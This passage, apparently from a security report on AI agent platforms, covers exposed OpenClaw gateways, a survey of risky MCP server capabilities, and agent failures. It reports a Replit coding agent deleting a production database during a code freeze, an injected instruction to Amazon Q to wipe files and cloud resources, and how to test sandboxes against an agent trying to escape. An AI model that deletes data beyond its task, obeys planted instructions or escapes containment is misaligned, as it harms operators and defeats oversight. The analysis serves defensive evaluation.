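By default, OpenClaw's control page is available only on the machine that runs it, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many operators have made the page public anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 such instances on January 31, 2026. Later figures vary enormously, for several reasons:

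- **What the search matched.** Censys looked for page titles containing the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed pages that already used the name OpenClaw.
- **How long the count lasted.** Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 instances for the security company Bitsight, but over the period from January 27 to February 8. Some may have been online only briefly.
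- **What counts as one instance.** According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. A later press report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives a much higher figure from the same company.
- **Whether anyone checked that the instance was live.** Claw Times, repeating a VentureBeat interview, gives almost 500,000, from a search of Censys data by Etay Maor of Cato Networks. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for March 31, also from Censys, but counts only machines that responded to a probe and identified themselves as OpenClaw.

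The last figure seems the most reliable, and CyberDesserts describes it as a sharp fall from February.

An exposed gateway may still keep strangers out. Most of the instances Censys found required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). Estimates of the share of instances with known weaknesses differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports 35.4%. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

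Somebody is looking for these gateways. A decoy server run by the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) recorded 52 probes for OpenClaw and other AI software between March 10 and April 13.

In Common Criteria terms, these counts are evidence about the environment. OpenClaw's threat model makes operators responsible for keeping the gateway off the public internet, and tens of thousands of them didn't. The platform may have worked entirely as promised, but an objective that assumes operators will do this protects fewer people than the developers might suppose.

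### What does Noma's survey of capabilities measure?

Noma, the company behind the ForcedLeak and ContextCrush findings, surveyed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for a 2026 report called *Lethal by Design*. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) reports Noma's findings that 76% of the MCP servers organisations used had high-risk capabilities and 62% of popular skills had at least one risky characteristic. One in four popular MCP servers let an agent run arbitrary code. The most common risk was the ability to change data or settings, found in 60% of servers and 57% of skills.

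These percentages measure what could happen if nothing else stopped it. The wholesaler's invoice skill would count as risky because it writes invoices and sends mail, but it needs to do both to be useful. An honest skill that emails a summary may need the same capability as a dishonest one that emails a password file. ClawHub's data illustrate the difficulty of telling them apart, since SkillSpector raised a data-exfiltration warning for 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub considered clean and 3.9% of those it considered suspicious.

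Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma's finding that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also handled untrusted input and sensitive data. An operator can therefore get all three parts of the lethal trifecta by installing one server. The survey doesn't show how many operators of such servers also had a sandbox, a proxy or a sensible approval rule.

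### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database containing records of more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. Security Boulevard attributes the deletion to the agent's own mistake and says the agent should never have had permission to run such commands.

The agent stayed within its permissions but clearly went beyond its task. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no technical limit to enforce it, and a database account that couldn't delete anything would have limited the damage. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but agents also overstepped their instructions in about a fifth of the test runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

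Security Boulevard goes too far in presenting the deletion as proof that Meta's Rule of Two has failed, because Meta had warned that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Its other example is an attack on Amazon's Q coding assistant, in which a hacker planted an instruction to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. This attack appears to meet all three of the rule's conditions, because the third includes changing anything as well as communicating externally, and an agent that can delete a company's cloud resources surely has access to a sensitive system. Security Boulevard counts only two, since no data left the machine.

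The Replit deletion is weak evidence about how well containment works, because the agent apparently faced no technical barrier. An agent that escaped a test environment and reached other systems would be more direct evidence, because such an environment is meant to contain it.

The lesson for a platform developer from such an escape would depend on how the agent got out. If someone had left a connection to the outside open, the configuration would need fixing. If the agent had broken through a correctly configured barrier, the barrier itself would need repair, and other platforms that use it might have the same problem.

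A developer who wants to rely on a sandbox's boundary has to test it with a capable agent that is trying to get out, as well as with ordinary malicious skills. Most of those skills are written on the assumption that the agent already has the access they need, so they do little to test the boundary.
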